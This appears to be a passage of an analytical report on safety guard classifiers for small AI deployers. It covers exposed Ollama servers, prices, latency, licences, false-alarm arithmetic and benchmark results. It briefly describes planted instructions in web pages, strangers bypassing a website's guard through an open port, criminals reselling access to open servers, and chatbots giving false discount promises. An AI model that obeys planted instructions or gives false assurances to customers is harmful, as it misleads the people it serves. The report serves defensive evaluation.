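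Other guards have far fewer pulls. gpt-oss-safeguard had 132,000 in April 2026, about six months after its release. Ollama's *Granite guardian models* page, which is under IBM's account rather than in the main library, showed 683 in May.

### Three kinds of operator

The difference a free guard could make depends on who runs the server and for whom, and the scans give only a rough idea of that. SentinelLABS places 56% of hosts on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home broadband. Xu and colleagues could classify 43% of their addresses by hostname, and 57% of those belonged to cloud and hosting companies.

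Many operators are probably private users, such as a student who runs a chat model on a gaming computer and uses it alone. A guard would check the student's own questions and sometimes block a harmless one, so the student can reasonably do without it. A guard makes more sense if a parent lets a child use the model, or if the model reads web pages and can run commands. A web page may contain planted instructions, and a small detector such as Prompt Guard might catch some of them.

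A business that exposed its server by mistake has more to gain from a guard model. A furniture shop that runs its website chatbot with an 8B model on a rented server, for example, is a deployer, and its customers may receive whatever the model writes. A 1B guard could check each answer using about one more gigabyte of memory. Some businesses may not know they have a server, since Censys found instances that software companies had apparently set up for their customers.

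But the guard would protect only the conversations on the shop's website. A stranger who finds the open port can call the chat model by name without going through the website's code, so the guard never checks the request.

The third kind of operator offers an unfiltered service on purpose. Some of the 201 hosts with "uncensored" prompts may belong to this group, though others may be private users who write violent fiction and left a port open. An operator who wrote instructions to remove a model's safeguards won't install a classifier that restores them, even a free one. A service that sells erotic roleplay but wants to exclude child sexual abuse may be a partial exception, since it could run Llama Guard with every category deleted except S4, child sexual exploitation.

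The person who offers the service does not always own the server. The Hacker News reports on a criminal operation that searched the internet for open model servers, tested the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount. In this case, the reseller is the deployer. The server's owner, who may be a student or a shop, pays for the electricity but does not control what the customers generate.

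### Why a login comes first

There is a good argument that the main problem is access rather than content. Strangers can use these servers because they have no login, and a text filter doesn't prevent that. Sysdig, a cloud security company, describes an attacker who ran a hacking tool on someone else's Ollama server without exploiting a software flaw, because the server accepted requests from anyone.

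Most of what strangers do on these servers never reaches a content filter. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, put 14 decoy model servers online and recorded requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything. About three quarters of all requests were for inventory information, such as lists of models and version numbers. A stranger can also delete a model or fill the disk without sending a prompt for a guard to classify.

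Even when a stranger does send a prompt, it may look harmless. SentinelLABS gives the example "Summarize the project roadmap", sent to a model that can search a company's documents. An employee might send the same prompt. A guard classifies the text without information about the sender, so it would have to block both requests or neither.

A login keeps out all of these strangers, needs no extra graphics memory, and never wrongly flags a harmless prompt. But only 2% of the 36,769 exposed AI endpoints found by Mysterium VPN researchers required one, according to *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026). The share among all AI servers could be higher, since such a search is much less likely to find servers that their owners have secured.

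The argument is right about the open port, but a login doesn't control what the model tells the people who can use it. After the furniture shop closes its port, its customers still talk to the same 8B model through the website, and a guard could catch a dangerous answer there. The shop needs the login first and may also want the guard.

Xu and colleagues followed servers running versions of Ollama with known security flaws, and owners had upgraded at most 2.9% of them in place by the end of the study. Owners who don't install a free security update are unlikely to install a guard, which requires adding a second model and writing the code to call it.

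Xu and colleagues therefore want Ollama's developers to include login or private-network controls in their instructions for remote access, and cloud companies to warn customers whose port is open. Ten cloud and hosting companies account for about 47% of the sightings in their data, so warning systems at a few companies could reach many owners. Ollama could also ship a small guard that runs by default. Most existing servers wouldn't get it, because few are upgraded, but new ones tend to run recent versions. Private users running those new servers would have good reason to turn the guard off.

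## What a guard costs a small company and how much it catches

A hosted guard costs a small company very little, but false alarms can be expensive. One example is a travel agency with five staff whose chatbot handles 100,000 exchanges a month, each made up of one customer message and one answer. Published prices, licences and test results show which guards are available to such an agency and how well they might work, but not whether similar companies have adopted one.

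### From nothing to a few hundred dollars a month

If the agency checks both the message and the answer, at 500 tokens per check, it runs 200,000 checks and uses 100 million tokens a month. Cloudflare charges $0.484 per million input tokens for Llama Guard 3 8B, so the agency would pay about $48. The verdicts are short and add only a few cents. The length of the template matters more, because Meta's full category descriptions run to several hundred tokens. At 1,500 tokens per check, the bill would be $145. PromptLayer's *Llama Guard 4 12B* page lists a lower price for the newer guard, $0.18 per million tokens, or about $18 a month at 500 tokens per check.

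Renting a graphics processor to run the guard makes little sense at this volume. A month has about 730 hours, so the processor would have to cost less than 7 cents an hour to beat Cloudflare's price. At an assumed 50 cents an hour, it would cost $365 a month and sit idle most of the time, since 200,000 checks a month average one every 13 seconds. The agency would need about 750,000 exchanges a month for renting to be cheaper.

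The agency can avoid the rental by using a guard that fits on a server it already has. Meta's Llama Guard 3 1B can check both messages and answers, and its compressed version takes up about a gigabyte. Meta also offers an 8-bit version of the 8B guard that is about 40% smaller than the full version. On Meta's English test of answers, the 8-bit version caught 92.5% of unsafe answers, compared with 93.1% for the full version, and both wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe ones.

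Among the substitute filters, OpenAI's moderation service is free but limits usage. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists a limit of 5,000 requests a day on the free tier and 10,000 on the first paid tier, and the agency needs about 6,700. Both tiers also stop at 10,000 tokens a minute. The agency averages about 2,300, but it would exceed the limit if a third of a day's traffic arrived within 90 minutes. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Rate limits for omni-moderation based on tier?*, one developer describes telling customers to put $100 or $200 into their OpenAI accounts just to reach a higher tier.

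If the chatbot runs on an OpenAI model, the agency can get moderation scores for the customer's message and the model's answer in the same request. The model writes its answer regardless of the scores, so the agency's code has to check them before showing the answer to the customer. When the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only at the end. OpenAI advises against blocking automatically based on these scores and warns that a sensible refusal can be flagged if it discusses harmful content.

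AWS (Amazon's cloud business) and Microsoft charge for their filters by length, in units of up to 1,000 characters. A 500-token check is roughly 2,000 characters of English, or two units, so the agency would use 400,000 units a month. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) set the price at $0.15 per 1,000 units, which comes to $60 a month. The European price in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* was about €0.26 in July 2026, or €103 a month. Microsoft offers 5,000 free units a month, enough for 1,250 of the agency's exchanges. A volunteer's reply to Dziaugys's question *Why are Content Safety input tokens so expensive?* (2025) quotes $0.38 per 1,000 units for the paid tier, or $152 a month.

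| Option | Price | Monthly cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B on Cloudflare | $0.484 per million tokens | $48 |
| Llama Guard 4, hosted | $0.18 per million tokens | $18 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B on a rented processor | $0.50 an hour (assumed) | $365 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B on an existing server | Free weights | No rental |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Free, with limits | $0 |
| AWS content filters | $0.15 per 1,000 units (2024) | $60 |
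| Microsoft's content filters | $0.38 per 1,000 units (2025) | $152 |

Price is therefore a poor explanation for why a company like this would have no filter. A careless deployer would also still have to choose to use one of the substitutes. AWS, for instance, applies a guardrail when the application refers to it in a request, and Cloudflare's customers have to switch Guardrails on.

### Delay and staff time

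*No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) timed several filters on harmless prompts and on attacks. Llama Guard took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds on average, OpenAI's moderation service just under 0.3, AWS's filter 0.2 and Microsoft's 0.07. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells a guardrail that did well in these tests, but they had no obvious reason to favour one rival over another. Timings depend on hardware, and Cloudflare reports about half a second for its own Llama Guard checks.

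If each check takes one second, the agency's customers would wait two seconds longer for a complete answer. The agency can hide the delay from the input check by starting the main model at the same time, then discarding the answer if the guard flags the message. The delay from the output check is harder to hide because customers would see nothing until the whole answer had been written and checked. If an answer takes six seconds to write, they would wait seven seconds for the first words, which used to appear almost at once.

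Microsoft's filter was the fastest of these four but the weakest on three of the five sets of attacks. On one set of harmful requests, its F1 score was 0.01, compared with 0.90 for Llama Guard. AWS's filter scored 0.92 on the same set but only 0.11 on a collection of popular harmless prompts, which implies that it flagged most of them. An agency that chose on price and speed alone could end up with a filter that misses almost all harmful requests or flags most harmless ones.

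Staff time probably costs more than the checks. If a developer's time is worth $50 an hour, two days spent connecting the guard, writing the message that blocked customers see and testing the result would cost the agency $800, as much as 16 months of checks on Cloudflare.

### Licences and the European clause

The Apache 2.0 guards, such as Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, impose few legal obligations on the agency. Meta's licences require a little more. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, any product or service that incorporates a Llama model must prominently display "Built with Llama", for example near the top of an "about" page. This seems to cover a chatbot whose only Llama component is its guard, even if another company made the main model. Meta's *LLAMA 3.1 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which comes with Llama Guard 3 8B, also requires a notice in any distributed copies of the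 model, but an agency that runs the guard on its own server doesn't distribute copies.

If the agency is based in the European Union, it probably has no right to run Llama Guard 4. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to multimodal Llama 4 models from people who live in the EU and companies whose main place of business is there. Llama Guard 4 appears to be one of these models, because it reads both images and text, Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, and NVIDIA lists it under the Llama 4 licence. This is an inference, since neither the policy nor Meta's FAQ mentions Llama Guard 4 by name, but a cautious lawyer would surely read the policy the same way.

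The restriction depends on where the company is based, so an American agency can run Llama Guard 4 and serve customers in Paris. It also exempts end users of products that contain such a model. It is less clear whether a French agency could call Llama Guard 4 through a hosting company, because an agency that builds the guard into its own chatbot is arguably more than an end user.

Llama Guard 3's 8B and 1B versions read only text, which should keep them outside the clause. In *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*, ptrdvn asked Meta about the same wording for a Llama 3.3 model, and Meta replied that the model is text only. A European agency would lose little by staying with Llama Guard 3. Meta optimised Llama Guard 4 for English, and in Meta's own tests in seven other languages its recall was 43%, slightly below Llama Guard 3's.

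### Nearly 4,000 false alarms a month

Suppose that 1% of the agency's 100,000 exchanges are harmful, and that the guard has a recall of 84% and a false-positive rate of 4%. The guard catches 840 of the 1,000 harmful exchanges and misses 160. It also flags 3,960 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Only 840 of its 4,800 flags are correct, a precision of 17.5%.

A travel agency's customers mostly ask about flights and luggage, so assuming that 1% of exchanges are harmful may be far too high. If only 0.1% are harmful, the guard catches 84 and misses 16. The number of false alarms hardly changes, at 3,996, so precision falls to 2.1%, which means about 49 of every 50 flags are wrong.

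| Share of exchanges that are harmful | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 840 | 160 | 3,960 | 17.5% |
| 0.1% | 84 | 16 | 3,996 | 2.1% |

Most of the cost depends on what the agency does with the flags. Spending one minute on each of the 4,800 flagged exchanges would take 80 hours a month, or about half of one employee's time. At $50 an hour, the agency would spend $4,000 a month reviewing the output of a $48 guard. Five people won't keep this up for long, so the realistic choices are to block automatically and accept that 4% of harmless exchanges fail, or to act on fewer flags by raising the threshold or ignoring some categories.

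### The benchmark of 14 open guards

The assumed 84% is close to the best recall reported in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026). The researchers, from the AI company Domyn, tested 14 open guards on 79,331 English texts. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, 83.97%, ahead of several larger models. Across all 14, the correlation between size and recall was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

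The table gives results for seven of the guards. The false-positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision. Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate on the benchmark was about 46%. HarmBench, a small part of the benchmark, consists of plainly harmful requests.

| Guard | Recall | False-positive rate | Recall on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 84% | 46% | 100% |
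| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 77% | 31% | 99% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 69% | 25% | 99% |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 64% | 24% | 69% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 45% | 12% | 82% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 33% | 11% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 25% | 7% | 81% |

Each guard with higher recall also has a higher false-positive rate, so the ranking partly reflects how readily each guard flags content. Harsh and colleagues counted Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. When they counted it as safe, recall fell to 47% and the false-positive rate to about 7%. That recall is still nearly twice gpt-oss-safeguard's at about the same false-positive rate, so strictness only partly explains Qwen3Guard's lead on this benchmark.

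At a false-positive rate of 46%, the agency's guard would wrongly flag over 45,000 exchanges a month, making the chatbot useless. The real rate would almost certainly be much lower, because few of the benchmark's "safe" texts can resemble a customer's question about hand luggage. They all come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text. Perspective, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated each text from 0 to 1, and Harsh and colleagues called a text unsafe if its highest score was above 0.5. About 79% of the "safe" texts scored between 0.3 and 0.5, so many of them must be rude or borderline.

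The "unsafe" labels have a similar problem. Perspective's scores also supplied 73% of these, so for most of the benchmark a guard gets credit for agreeing with another classifier. This penalises guards with a different policy. Llama Guard 4 caught only 12% of the texts labelled as profanity, but none of its categories covers swearing. Its 92% on HarmBench is a better guide to how it handles requests for dangerous help. Qwen3Guard caught only 55% of the forbidden requests in StrongREJECT, another part of the benchmark, even though several weaker guards caught them all.

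Harsh and colleagues argue that recall is the main measure for safety, because missing harmful content is riskier than flagging harmless content. That may be right for a service used by suicidal teenagers. But a guard could reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so recall is of little use to the travel agency without the false-positive rate.

Scores for a single guard also vary widely between tests. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 3 8B reports a recall of 93% and a false-positive rate of 4% on English answers. Meta later compared the model with Llama Guard 4 on a different in-house test. Hugging Face's announcement gives the gaps between the two models' scores, which imply that Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 65% and a false-positive rate of 14%. The later test weights each harm category equally, which may explain some of the difference.

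Microsoft researchers found even lower recall on a harder mix of texts. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three open guards on 13 public datasets, many of them made up of jailbreaks or planted instructions. Qwen3Guard 8B missed 46% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 7% of the safe ones. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b missed 49% and wrongly flagged 6%, so the large gap between these two families in the 14-guard benchmark almost disappears. With Qwen3Guard's rates and 1% harmful traffic, the agency would catch 540 harmful exchanges and wrongly flag 6,930 safe ones.

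Faulkner and colleagues warn that benchmark results may be a poor guide to performance on a live product. A false-positive rate of 4% is a reasonable guess for the agency, but relying on 84% recall would be unwise.

### Tests on real chatbot failures

All these benchmarks use texts that someone collected or wrote to be harmful. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses incidents in which chatbots embarrassed the organisations running them or cost them money. The researchers, from the AI testing company Giskard, reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which they had all or large parts of the conversation. They also wrote a version of each conversation in which the chatbot behaves properly. They then ran ten moderation systems on both sets and, for comparison, three general-purpose chatbots acting as moderators.

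| System | Failures caught, of 68 | Corrected versions wrongly flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 | 35 |
| Granite Guardian | 34 | 17 |
| Microsoft's filters | 33 | 1 |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 | 12 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 | 12 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 8 | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-4o as moderator | 61 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as moderator | 60 | 3 |

Llama Guard and Prompt Guard together caught 43% of the failures and wrongly flagged 18% of the corrected conversations. (Le Jeune and colleagues publish higher false-positive rates because they divide the false alarms by the number of flags.) OpenAI's free service caught only 12% but never flagged a corrected conversation. Microsoft's filters had one of the best results here, catching 49% with a single false alarm, although they did badly on most of the attacks in Kumar and colleagues' tests.

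With only 68 conversations in the sample, chance alone could put Llama Guard's true figure anywhere between about 31% and 54%. Le Jeune and colleagues say the dataset shouldn't be used as a quantitative benchmark. The selection probably also makes filters look worse than they are. Customers can't post screenshots of bad answers that a filter stopped, so public incidents are mostly ones that existing protections missed or that happened where there were none.

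### Why a guard can miss a false refund promise

A simpler cause of the low detection rates is that most harm taxonomies hardly cover misinformation, which was the most common problem in RealHarm and appeared in more than a third of the incidents. This gap would matter a great deal to a travel agency. In one incident, Air Canada's chatbot made false claims about a discount.

A customer might ask the agency's chatbot, "Can I still cancel my Lisbon trip for free?" The chatbot might reply, "Of course! You can cancel free of charge up to 24 hours before departure," when the agency's actual deadline is 14 days. The answer is polite and contains no violence, sex or crime. Llama Guard's category for specialised advice covers financial, medical and legal advice, and a cancellation deadline isn't ordinarily any of these. The guard should label the answer safe, which would be correct under its policy.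 It can't tell from the text that the answer is false, and it doesn't have the agency's terms to check against.

The same reply would be true at another company, so a better harm classifier wouldn't help. The agency needs a check that compares the answer with its own documents. AWS and Microsoft both sell such "grounding" checks alongside their content filters. More crudely, the agency could use a policy prompt to have gpt-oss-safeguard flag any answer that promises a refund, and have the application send those customers to a person.

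General-purpose chatbots did much better on RealHarm, catching between 51 and 61 of the 68 failures. This is some evidence that a capable model with the right instructions can spot problems that a standard guard misses. But the comparison favours the chatbots. Le Jeune and colleagues gave them RealHarm's own list of hazards, which came from the same incidents, and had them assess the whole conversation, while the ten moderation systems assessed one message or turn at a time. GPT-4o also drafted the corrected versions, so it may have been less likely to flag them. And some incidents, such as the collapse of Microsoft's Tay, are so famous that the chatbots' training data probably included accounts of them.

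A general model used as a moderator is slower and costs more than a guard. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o took about a second with a simple prompt but more than four when it reasoned first. Still, a company that wants to catch unauthorised discounts may do better with a general model given a page of the company's rules than with any guard that has a fixed taxonomy.

### Is a partial filter worth having?

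A guard can pay for itself without catching everything. Suppose each wrongly blocked exchange costs the agency 50 cents in lost bookings and irritation. With 1% harmful traffic, the false alarms cost $1,980 a month and the checks $48, so the guard is worth running if stopping a harmful exchange is worth more than about $2.40 on average. With 0.1% harmful traffic, that threshold rises to about $24. A screenshot of a travel chatbot explaining how to smuggle drugs through an airport would do far more damage than that, but many flagged exchanges will be ones that do almost none, such as a customer swearing at the chatbot.

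The main model's refusals further reduce the guard's benefit but not its false alarms. If the main model already refuses 900 of the 1,000 harmful requests, only 100 harmful answers remain for the guard to stop. At 84% recall it would stop 84 of them, though the real number would probably be lower, since requests that get past one model are likely to be harder for another to recognise.

Seeing a guard running may falsely reassure the agency's owner, who then stops looking for problems. There seems to be no direct evidence on how often this happens, but it is plausible because customers complain about false alarms, while missed harm mostly goes unseen. With 0.1% harmful traffic, the 16 missed exchanges are spread among nearly 96,000 unflagged ones, so someone reading at random would go through about 6,000 before finding one. The agency could run a guard with a recall of 40% for years and believe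 that it was getting the advertised 84%. It would also be under steady pressure to loosen the filter, because every complaint would be about blocking too much.

A small company can reduce this problem with little effort. It can run the guard on 1,000 past exchanges without blocking anything and read the 40 or so flags, which gives a fair estimate of the false-positive rate in under an hour. To test recall, it can write 50 messages it does not want its chatbot to answer, including some about its own prices and terms, and count how many the guard misses. Fifty messages are too few to measure recall precisely, but they will show whether the guard is missing an entire category of unwanted messages.

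The argument about false assurance justifies testing a guard, but it is a weak reason to go without one. An agency that would otherwise have no filter is unlikely to be reading its logs carefully, so a guard wouldn't make it much less vigilant. The travel agency should first make sure the chatbot's answers match its terms, because wrong answers about bookings are probably more common and more expensive for it than answers about weapons. A company that makes a companion app for teenagers should put the guard first, and accept more false alarms to catch more content about self-harm.
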